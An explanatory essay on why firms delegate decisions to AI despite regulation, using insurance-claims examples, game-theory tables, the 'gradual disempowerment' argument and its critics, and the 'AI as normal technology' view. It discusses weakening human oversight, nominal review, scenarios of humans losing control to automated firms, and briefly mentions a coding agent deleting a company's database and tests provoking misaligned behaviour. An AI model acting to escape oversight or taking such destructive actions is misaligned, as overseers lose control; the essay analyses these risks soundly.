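# Why firms hand decisions to AI even under regulation, and whether collective restraint can work

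## Delegating decisions to AI, and why one firm alone finds restraint hard

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's decision take effect without a person having judged the case. Firms do this because it is faster and cheaper than paying staff to judge each case, but it weakens human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop what the system decides. A firm that keeps full oversight while its rivals drop it has higher costs and may lose business to them. A country that requires oversight while its neighbours do not may lose firms. Restraint can therefore fail even when many people would prefer it. People disagree about how strong this pressure is, whether anyone should resist it, and whether companies or governments can hold back together.

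Engineers graded how much people delegate to machines long before current AI systems existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels for AI agents, software that takes actions as well as producing text. Each level is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale runs from the operator, who directs everything, to the observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

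For an insurer deciding claims, four steps are enough. Suppose that a claims handler costs the firm $1 a minute and needs 30 minutes to decide a claim unaided. (These numbers are invented, as are the other handling times below.)

### Four steps from advice to no review

At the first step, the AI advises and a handler decides. Allianz, the German insurer, built a system like this in Australia for claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents check the policy, the weather records and signs of fraud, work out a payout, and pass a summary to a person who makes the payment decision. A claim reaches that person within five minutes of filing, and Allianz says the system cut processing and settlement time by 80%. An insurer can therefore get much of the speed without delegating the decision. In the invented example,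 a good summary cuts the handler's time to ten minutes and saves $20 of the original $30.

The handler is still responsible for mistakes at this step, provided that they actually judge the case. In minutes published by the NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best tests this by asking whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. If not, the firm has nominal review, in which a human signs off but almost never changes the outcome. KFF Health News points to reporting by ProPublica and others on health insurers that used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review.

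Firms also have legal reasons to say that their employees make the decisions and AI only assists. Two Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that it scrutinized Black policyholders' claims more closely. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but argued that employees decided each claim individually. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) explains that if the court agrees, the homeowners may have to sue one by one instead of as a class. The same description worked against the health insurer United. Its policies promise that physicians make the care decisions, so calling the AI only a guide put the responsibility on physicians and exposed United to a claim for breach of contract.

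At the second step, the AI's decision goes out unless a person objects. A handler who glances at each claim for two minutes costs $2 per claim, so the firm has now saved $28. Some firms skip the glance and have the system refer doubtful cases to staff. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, while staff handled those on which the system was uncertain. The weakness of this arrangement is that no handler sees a claim when the system is confident but wrong.

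Often the only person left to object is the customer. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US state insurance legislators, cited figures from the health policy organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. Patients appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients therefore overturned about 96 and left 883 unchallenged. A right to object is a weak safeguard when nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged, even though appeals against those refusals would probably have succeeded less often, since people with strong cases are likelier to appeal. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

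At the third step, a person reviews a sample of decisions after the fact. Re-examining one claim in twenty, at ten minutes each, costs 50 cents per claim. Sampling is good at finding patterns but misses most individual errors. If 300 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 500 will turn up about 15 of them, and the other 285 will stand unless the firm reopens them. Imsirovic advised the regulators to look for what a company changed after its monitoring found a problem. He considered a dashboard weak evidence of control if it never led to any changes.

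At the fourth step no one reviews the AI's decisions, and the firm saves the last 50 cents. It finds errors when a claimant complains or the accounts look odd. Imsirovic warned that when systems act on their own, one error can set off others before a person can intervene. He also warned that many insurers may depend on the same supplier, so one fault could affect them all. But he told the regulators that insurers' use of such systems is still mostly in early pilots. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though they allow for exceptions, such as when information is so complex that a human reviewer would add mistakes.

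| Step | Staff cost per claim | Saved, out of $30 | Who can catch a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | $10 | $20 | The handler, on every claim |
| AI decides unless a person objects | $2 | $28 | The handler, if a glance is enough; otherwise the claimant |
| A person reviews samples | $0.50 | $29.50 | A reviewer, on one claim in twenty; otherwise the claimant |
| No one reviews | $0 | $30 | The claimant |

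On these numbers, the early steps bring nearly all the savings and the last one brings very little, though real firms may differ. Lemonade, a US insurer built around AI, reports only the overall drop in cost, not the savings from each step. Its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the cost of handling a pet claim at $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025. That is the company's own figure, and the drop reflects better software and larger scale as well as delegation. Crowdfund Insider's *Insurtech Lemonade Reports Steady Q4 2025 Results, Moving Toward Profitability* puts the firm's claims-handling expenses at 6%, against an industry average of 9%. A gap that size gives a firm room to charge less than its rivals.

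The insurer loses money when its system pays a claim it should have refused, but the claimant bears the loss when the system refuses a claim it should have paid. Carroll also cited a KFF survey of patients who had had claims denied, in which 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, and 55% paid more than they had expected. Economists call such costs externalities, meaning costs or benefits of a decision that fall on someone other than the decision-maker. Insurers have so far been more willing to automate approvals than denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reports that in a 2022 survey of US car insurers, 96 companies used AI claims models to inform adjusters, nine used them to approve claims, and none used them to deny claims. Allianz likewise sends possible rejections of Australian food claims to experienced handlers, so a person checks the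 decisions where the claimant would otherwise bear the error.

### Replacing workers and building stronger AI

A firm can cut staff without delegating decisions to AI, though the two are easily confused. In the invented example, the largest cut in staff time comes at the first step, where a person still decides every claim. An insurer that needs ten minutes per claim instead of thirty could dismiss two thirds of its handlers at that step. It could also keep them all, and Allianz presents its Australian system as a way to free staff for complex or distressing cases. Lemonade added 1.2 million customers between late 2022 and the end of 2025 while its headcount fell by 6%. That means less work per customer, but outsiders can learn little from these figures about who or what made the decisions. A rule that protects jobs may do nothing for oversight, and vice versa.

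The race to build stronger AI is also a separate matter. It runs mainly between frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, whereas an insurer can delegate decisions to quite simple software. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent independently of its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Stronger models do make delegation more tempting, but limiting how insurers use AI would require agreement among different parties than limiting how fast AI improves.

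### Two insurers and one table

An insurer can have reason to delegate claims decisions to AI even if it would rather that nobody did. In an invented example, two insurers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves, by having a handler judge every claim, or to delegate. Each earns a profit of 3 if both restrain themselves. Delegating changes profits in three ways. It saves a firm 1. A firm that delegates alone can also cut its prices and take customers worth 1 from its rival. But each firm that delegates costs *both* firms 1, because wrongly refused claimants make the public distrust insurers in general.

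| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A delegates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The table shows that if B restrains itself, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining itself. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by restraining itself. Delegating is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. The same is true for B. Both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by not restraining itself, though all would be better off if everyone did. Game theorists call the two-party version a prisoner's dilemma.

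A promise does not help much here. If A believes B's promise to restrain, A's best reply is still to delegate and collect 4.

Now suppose that courts and newspapers are hard on an insurer that departs from its industry's normal practice, which lowers a lone delegator's payoff from 4 to 2. If both firms delegate, delegation is the normal practice, so there is no penalty and the other payoffs stay the same. A's best reply to restraint is now restraint (3 against 2), and its best reply to delegation is still delegation (2 against 1). The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each firm wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, but both firms do better under mutual restraint. A promise to restrain can hold in this game, because a firm that expects its rival to keep the promise gains by keeping it too. But with these payoffs, restraint has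 the higher expected payoff for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to restrain.

The two games call for different policies. In the dilemma, delegating beats restraint by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so a regulator has to impose an average penalty of more than 1 for delegating. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 4. A voluntary pledge would fail. In the coordination game, a pledge may be enough if it sets a common starting date and lets each firm see what the other is doing, and heavy fines would be wasteful.

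The distinction between them is less clear when insurers compete year after year, because A can threaten to delegate permanently if B ever does. Under the first table, that threat makes restraint worthwhile for B as long as B values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But the threat works only if A can tell that B has delegated, which is hard because nominal review looks much like real review from outside.

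Both tables leave out members of the public, including claimants who are wrongly refused, except through the insurers' reputation, and customers who gain from lower premiums and quicker payouts. An outcome that suits both firms may therefore not suit everyone else. The payoffs are also assumptions, and formal models of over-automation are attempts to work out whether real payoffs make delegation the dominant strategy.

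### Firms under a law, and the governments that write it

A law that binds both insurers can solve the problem between them. If each must have a person judge every refusal, neither can win customers by skipping that work. The same problem can then arise between the governments that make the laws. In the table, two governments would replace the two insurers, strict rules would replace restraint, and jobs and tax revenue would replace customers. Each government may gain by having laxer rules than the other, and both may end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

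A race to the bottom occurs when competing firms or governments lower their standards in turn to avoid losing business to one another. The phrase goes back to American company law. New Jersey passed a permissive corporation law in 1890 to attract companies, and Delaware set out to copy it. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a firm moves or relabels an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. For example, an insurer could process its claims in another country, or keep them where they are and call its decision system "decision support".

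American health insurance already has both levels. California passed a law in 2024 that bars AI tools used in coverage review from replacing health-care providers' individual decisions, but only nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. A federal executive order is meant to override most state regulation of AI. The order's stated reason, as the trade outlet PYMNTS recounts, is that excessive state rules thwart American leadership in a global technological race, which applies the argument about rival governments to other countries. How much such competition weakens strict rules is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on what makes a firm subject to them. State insurance law generally follows the place where the insurer sells the policy, so a health insurer that moved its head office to Nevada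 would still face California's limits unless it gave up its Californian customers.

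## The view that competition will force firms to delegate

Some AI researchers think competition will push firms to delegate most of their decisions to AI, whatever managers or the public would prefer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that people could gradually lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system trying to seize power. In the paper's account, these institutions serve people fairly well today because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, people may lose their influence, perhaps for good. The case also appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is an argument about incentives and does not rest on an experiment.

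### Four incentives to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that keeps strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". The disadvantage comes mostly from delay. Suppose one online shop lets its AI change prices every minute, while another has a manager approve the changes each evening. The second shop pays for an hour of the manager's time, but it also loses the sales that better prices would have won during the day. Kulveit and colleagues add that close oversight may not work even where firms try it, because AI labour will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to follow.

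They do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be, though the strength of the argument depends on it. If oversight adds 1% to a firm's costs, a rival without it can charge about 1% less, and the firm's good reputation might make up the difference. If it adds 20%, few firms could sustain it where customers shop on price. The argument is therefore much stronger for securities trading, where speed can decide who gets the deal, than for a law firm whose clients are paying for a partner's judgement.

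AI labour is also easy to copy. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI system at any hour and in any country for the price of the computing. This affects how fast a firm can grow as well as what it spends. An insurer that has delegated its claims decisions could take on twice as many customers next month, while one that relies on human handlers would have to recruit and train more of them first. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour the firms that can expand.

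The law gives firms a further reason to choose AI, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while using AI brings few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour and payroll charges add $5. An AI system that does the same work for $27 costs more than the wage but less than the $30 the firm pays in total, so the firm switches because of the charges. The description of AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" is too strong for some industries. California, for example, limits the use of AI in health coverage decisions. But a rule about how an insurer uses AI does not change payroll charges, so this part of the incentive would remain under a good deal of AI regulation.

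The last incentive works through expectations. If people think AI will soon do a job, students have less reason to train for it and firms have less reason to teach it. That leaves fewer skilled people, which makes automation more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It could damage oversight well before AI is good enough to work alone. For instance, the experienced handlers who check claims that Allianz might reject presumably learned on ordinary claims, which insurers automate first.

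### Why the authors expect rules to give way

Kulveit and colleagues favour laws that require human oversight, but doubt they would hold for long. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, and the authors expect strong incentives to delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". A firm could, for example, have people approve AI decisions without properly checking them. The authors see a similar problem between countries. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

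Firms can also try to change the rules. Proponents of this view cite the precedent of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. They fear a loop in which delegation makes firms richer, the firms spend some of the money on lobbying and publicity, and the looser rules that result make them richer still. Judging how far anyone has weakened AI laws in this way requires evidence from the laws themselves.

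This claim about lobbying does not fit easily with the idea that firms are trapped. The two insurers in the earlier example were both better off under mutual restraint, so both should have lobbied for a law that bound them equally. Firms would fight the law only if delegation made the whole industry richer while the harm fell on outsiders, such as claimants. In that case competition is not really what drives them to delegate, since a monopoly would do the same. Companies that sell AI systems gain from delegation in any industry, and Kulveit and colleagues give them as a present-day example of firms with a reason to resist regulation. The lobbying argument is most convincing for these suppliers and for industries that can push the harm onto others.

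### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea is older than the paper. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about "multipolar failure", in which harm comes from the interaction of many AI systems and institutions, with none of them in charge. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell developed one such story, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate to act faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because the deals close sooner. A firm that keeps human approvers is then at a disadvantage both as a competitor and as a business partner. Eventually the automated companies supply one another in a "production web" and have no commercial reason to look after people. In 2024 Critch wrote that this kind of gradual handover added a 50% chance of human extinction to the other risks from AI.

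In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection tends to favour selfish species and that he expected competition to do the same among AI systems, as firms keep and copy whichever ones perform best. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, trouble arises even if AI systems are perfectly obedient, because it comes from what firms and governments find it profitable to ask of them.

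### The argument as premises

The case can be put in seven steps:

1. AI systems will come to make most business decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. A firm that keeps people in charge of those decisions gives up much of the gain.
3. Customers and investors will leave such firms quickly enough that they must delegate or shrink.
4. Laws and agreements will not remove the pressure, because firms will evade or weaken them and countries will compete.
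5. Firms will therefore delegate most of their decisions.
6. The economy and the state serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
7. People will therefore lose most of their influence over both, and will be worse off.

The first four premises are empirical. The claim that AI will outperform people at most business decisions is a forecast, and recent progress has made it much more plausible than it was when the paper came out in January 2025. Researchers can already use market data to test, industry by industry, whether oversight is expensive and whether customers leave the firms that pay for it. They can use formal models to study the related question of whether delegation is a dominant strategy. Whether laws will fail depends on politics, and the answer could differ between countries.

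The claim that institutions serve people because they need people is also empirical, but it is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has seen an economy that could do without human labour. Their closest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Whether people would be worse off is partly a value judgement, since Kulveit and colleagues count a loss of control as a great loss even if everyone stays rich.

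### How experts rated competitive dynamics

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on the subject. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed every round. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts rated each of these risks twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as usual, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts"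 to reduce the risks.

Experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score among 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), or 7% with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

These numbers support the view of Kulveit and colleagues only indirectly. The category covers AI developers and states that race to build and release systems, not insurers or shops that delegate decisions. Only 68 of the experts claimed expertise in it. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. One participant made a more relevant comment about over-reliance, writing that firms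 which buy AI models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations".

The drop from 16.6% to 7% is weak evidence either way about this view. It suggests that modest measures would remove more than half of the danger, but the survey told the experts to assume that organisations and governments would make the effort, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition will stop them. At least one participant was more hopeful about this, and thought that AI developers could ease competition with a little coordination, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurer that polices its members.

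### Objections and replies

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced. Cowen expects many people to own AI, since developers are already copying strong models cheaply. A person would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them, but this rarely ruins anyone because the rest of society does not collude. Cowen sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people either, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is more likely.

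The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the paper, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that its argument does not involve collusion. That seems right, because in the two-insurer game each firm delegates independently and the harm comes from their failure to coordinate. Spreading AI among more owners would add competitors and might make the problem worse. Mowshowitz also thinks the paper should state the premise that owners will let their AI systems act autonomously, because those who keep interfering will lose to those who don't. Owners would then not control what their AI systems do.

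*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Tom Davidson, raises more detailed objections, though Davidson calls them rough notes. Davidson accepts that people will end up doing almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks this would be good if the AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their owners want. People are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand over to something better could be "a grave mistake". Competition also gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own capital, because a person can let an AI system invest their money without oversight and still own the proceeds. Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands, which is bad but is not the same as everyone losing power.

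Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would let themselves be pushed aside. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson's reasoning may hold for a few dozen leaders, but it does not carry over to thousands of insurers and retailers, who cannot watch one another so closely. Davidson relies on governments to regulate those firms, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that regulation to fail.

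Kulveit, writing alone, answers such arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. People who hear that workers will lose economic power tend to reply that the state will redistribute the money. When told that the state will also need its citizens less, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will keep it accountable. Kulveit considers each reply reasonable by itself, but thinks that together they only move the problem from one institution to another, because all of these institutions come to depend less on people at the same time. Kulveit also doubts that most people will have an AI system that is loyal to them personally, since powerful companies and governments will build the best ones. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that ordinary people will keep their influence, but a weaker one to Davidson, who already expects most of them to lose it.

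Another co-author, David Duvenaud, responded to the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that owning assets now does not guarantee a share of future wealth. But the aristocrats lost ground to other *people*, who owned the factories, so the example fits Davidson's forecast of concentrated power at least as well as the paper's forecast.

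Davidson and the paper's defenders largely agree that firms will delegate decisions to AI, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because nobody in the exchange measured how much business a firm loses by keeping people in charge.

### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring the problem, for example what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. They would also tax AI-generated revenue and use the money to support people and subsidise human participation in key sectors, which would narrow the cost gap that payroll charges create. To strengthen people's influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, better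 forecasting tools, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They also call for basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay responsive to human wishes.

They do not claim that this would be enough. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and much less effective without international coordination. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they think it is still possible to intervene. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, particularly about mandatory oversight. A reviewer who does not understand the decisions, and who expects to be fired for slowing them down, has a strong incentive to approve whatever the AI system recommends.

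## The view that firms have their own reasons to hold back

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their argument suggests that firms face less competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI than Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a firm that relies on an unreliable system can hurt itself.

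### Capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and it usually takes longest. An insurer can buy access to a stronger model on the day it comes out, but its staff must then connect the model to the policy records, test it on old claims and rewrite the handlers' procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

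They have kept to this position while AI has improved quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a better model does not remove them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows for one exception, a sudden break with the past such as AI that builds ever better AI.

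They do not want a person to approve every AI decision. Like Kulveit and colleagues, who say something close to this, they think such approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or causes the firm to lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect firms to keep control over the system as a whole, for example by monitoring it and limiting what it can access. A firm could therefore delegate thousands of individual decisions and still have human oversight.

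*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) applies the idea to programming. AI writes more and more of the code, while people decide what to build, test the product and take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep those jobs. They write that shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a firm's survival because today's AI is so unreliable.

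### Errors that cost the firm itself

Whether a firm keeps a check depends on how often the check catches a mistake, how much harm the mistake does, and who bears the harm. In the earlier invented example, a two-minute glance at each claim cost the insurer $2. If the glance catches one wrong decision in every 100 claims, and each wrong decision would do $500 of harm, it prevents an average of $5 of harm per claim. An insurer that bore all the harm would keep the glance. If claimants bear 70% of the harm, the glance saves the insurer only $1.50 per claim, so dropping it is cheaper. The glance pays for itself only if the insurer bears at least 40% of the harm.

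This reason for restraint is strongest when the harm falls on the firm itself, as when a coding agent deletes the company's database. It is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, or appears only after the manager who cut the reviewers has collected a bonus and left.

The US car insurers in the 2022 survey automated approvals before refusals, which does not fit the simplest version of the argument. An insurer that cared only about its direct losses would do the reverse. Something else must make refusals risky for these insurers, and the obvious candidates are lawsuits and bad publicity.

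Managers also have to know how unreliable their systems are. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. They take this as a sign that executives fall for misleading stories about AI replacing jobs. Executives who cut staff before the technology is working may also remove checks on it too early, and discover the mistake only when something goes wrong.

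### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make the firm bear some of the harm it causes. In the example, claimants bear $350 of each $500 error. If they always recovered that money, the insurer would bear the full $500 and keep the glance. If only one in ten recovers it, the insurer's average cost per error rises from $150 to $185, and the glance still costs more than it saves. About one in seven would have to recover the money for the insurer to keep the glance. Liability therefore gives firms less reason to hold back when people do not know they have been wronged, cannot prove it, or have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

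*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists liability, market incentives and regulation as the reasons companies in most industries develop their products responsibly. It argues that AI companies have weaker forms of the same incentives, and that competition could weaken them further by rewarding speed. This argument is about companies that build AI. A hospital or bank that uses AI works under older and more detailed rules, so liability may restrain the user more than the developer.

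A firm can also insure itself against AI errors. If an accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns, its insurer will pay for the mistakes, so the insurer has a reason to charge more or refuse cover if nobody checks the returns. The firm then pays for a possible future loss through this year's premium, which even a short-sighted manager will notice.

This works only if the insurer can tell real checks from nominal ones. If careful and careless firms pay the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because a firm that drops its checks keeps the savings while the insurer pays for the extra mistakes. Insurers also have only a short record of losses from new AI systems to use in setting premiums. And if many firms use the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer that fears this may exclude AI errors from its policies. The firm then bears the loss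 and has more reason to be careful, unless it is so small that the loss would bankrupt it.

### Reputation and customers who want a person

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how expensive a loss of trust can be. In October 2023 California suspended its permits to run cars without drivers in San Francisco. According to Wolf Street's *Cruise Driverless Vehicles in San Francisco Suspended by California DMV Effective Immediately* (2023), the state said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could keep testing only with a safety driver behind the wheel, while its rival Waymo continued to operate. General Motors had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, according to press reporting in Slashdot's *After Suspending Its Self-Driving Cars, Cruise Takes Steps to Win Back Trust*, and the shutdown endangered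 Cruise's goal of $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

The more careful competitor gained in this case, contrary to what we would expect in a simple race. But the market did not do this alone, since a regulator had the power to take Cruise off the road. Reputation is also a weak restraint on errors that outsiders cannot see or trace to the firm. Robotaxis crash in public, while an insurer's wrong refusals affect one household at a time, and a pattern may stay hidden for years.

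Some customers want a person to decide even when a machine would do it better. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people hold back progress by resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. This resistance suggests that demand for human involvement can outlast the errors that first justified it. A firm can charge extra for a human decision if its customers value one and can tell whether they are getting it. That is less likely where customers shop mainly on price, or where someone else picks the supplier, as employers often do with health insurance. It is least likely if the customers are automated companies, as in Critch and Russell's story.

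### The cost of reorganising work

Firms have to spend money fitting AI to their work before it saves them any. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a model by Svanberg and colleagues that predicts when firms will automate tasks with computer vision, software that interprets images. The model accounts for wages, how well the system must perform, and whether buying it makes financial sense for the firm. It predicts a burst of automation in tasks where AI is already worth the cost, then a slower phase in which firms automate the remaining tasks only as new business models emerge or AI becomes much cheaper.

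How quickly a firm recovers the cost of adopting AI depends heavily on its size. Suppose an AI claims system costs $200,000 to adapt and saves $30 a claim. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year recovers the money in under two weeks, while one with 2,000 claims needs more than three years. Suppliers can narrow this gap by selling a finished system to many small insurers, and a new company can avoid much of the cost by designing its work around AI from the start.

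Other parts of the work can also limit the gains from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 software developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They think releases grew less because people still had to decide what to build and check the result.

Reorganisation costs do more to delay the adoption of AI than to protect human oversight afterwards. A firm may need a year to build a system that summarises claims for a handler, but once the system is running, it needs only an email to tell the handler to stop reading the summaries.

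### How reliable the systems are

Most of these reasons are stronger when AI makes more mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Even much more accurate models gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when the researchers reworded a request, and often failed to predict when they were likely to succeed. That last fault matters to firms that let AI decide the easy cases and refer the doubtful ones to staff. Developers have released stronger models since the paper came out, however.

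In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, open-ended tasks. They had begun to test whether agents built on the leading models can do AI research by themselves, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

That result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only for some kinds of work. Open-ended research is much harder to specify than deciding whether an insurance policy covers a cracked windscreen.

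In programming, careless use of agents already does visible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. The developers kept only 44% of the code that the agents produced. Agent-written code that nobody supervised or reviewed introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers volunteered their sessions, so they may not be typical. Such flaws harm both the firm that ships the code and its customers.

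Courts and customers also can't respond to a failure they don't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and points to two incidents that came to light later, one involving the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that limits in the European reporting rules could let similar incidents go unreported.

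Individual incidents cannot show how often agents fail, because reports of them don't include the number of tasks that went well. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stories of badly supervised agents spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that other firms learn from these stories to be careful. They also admit that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use is increasing in high-stakes work.

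### Whether the restraints last as AI improves

One objection is that better models will remove firms' reasons to hold back. If a $2 glance at each claim catches one error per 1,000 claims instead of one per 100, it prevents only 50 cents of harm per claim. An insurer would rightly drop it, even if it bore all the harm. Checks on very costly errors should last longer. If an error would do $1 million of harm, a $2 check is worthwhile even if it catches an error in only one of 100,000 cases, provided the firm would have to pay for the harm.

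Developers are working to make the errors rarer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model tested on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If so, competition makes AI safer to use, which also makes it harder to justify spending money on human oversight.

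AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, or that control without alignment can make it safe. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it will, AI could also take over the jobs of deciding what to build and checking the result.

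In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify precisely enough, and people to keep the rest because they will not trust AI with "unknown unknowns". But an insurance policy is an attempt to specify in advance which claims the insurer will pay. So even on Narayanan's account, we should expect AI to take over ordinary claims decisions and people to keep the strange cases and the design of the system.

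Reliable AI would not resolve Kulveit and colleagues' main concern either, because people could lose their influence even if every AI decision were correct. That loss is an externality, so no firm has a private reason to prevent it.

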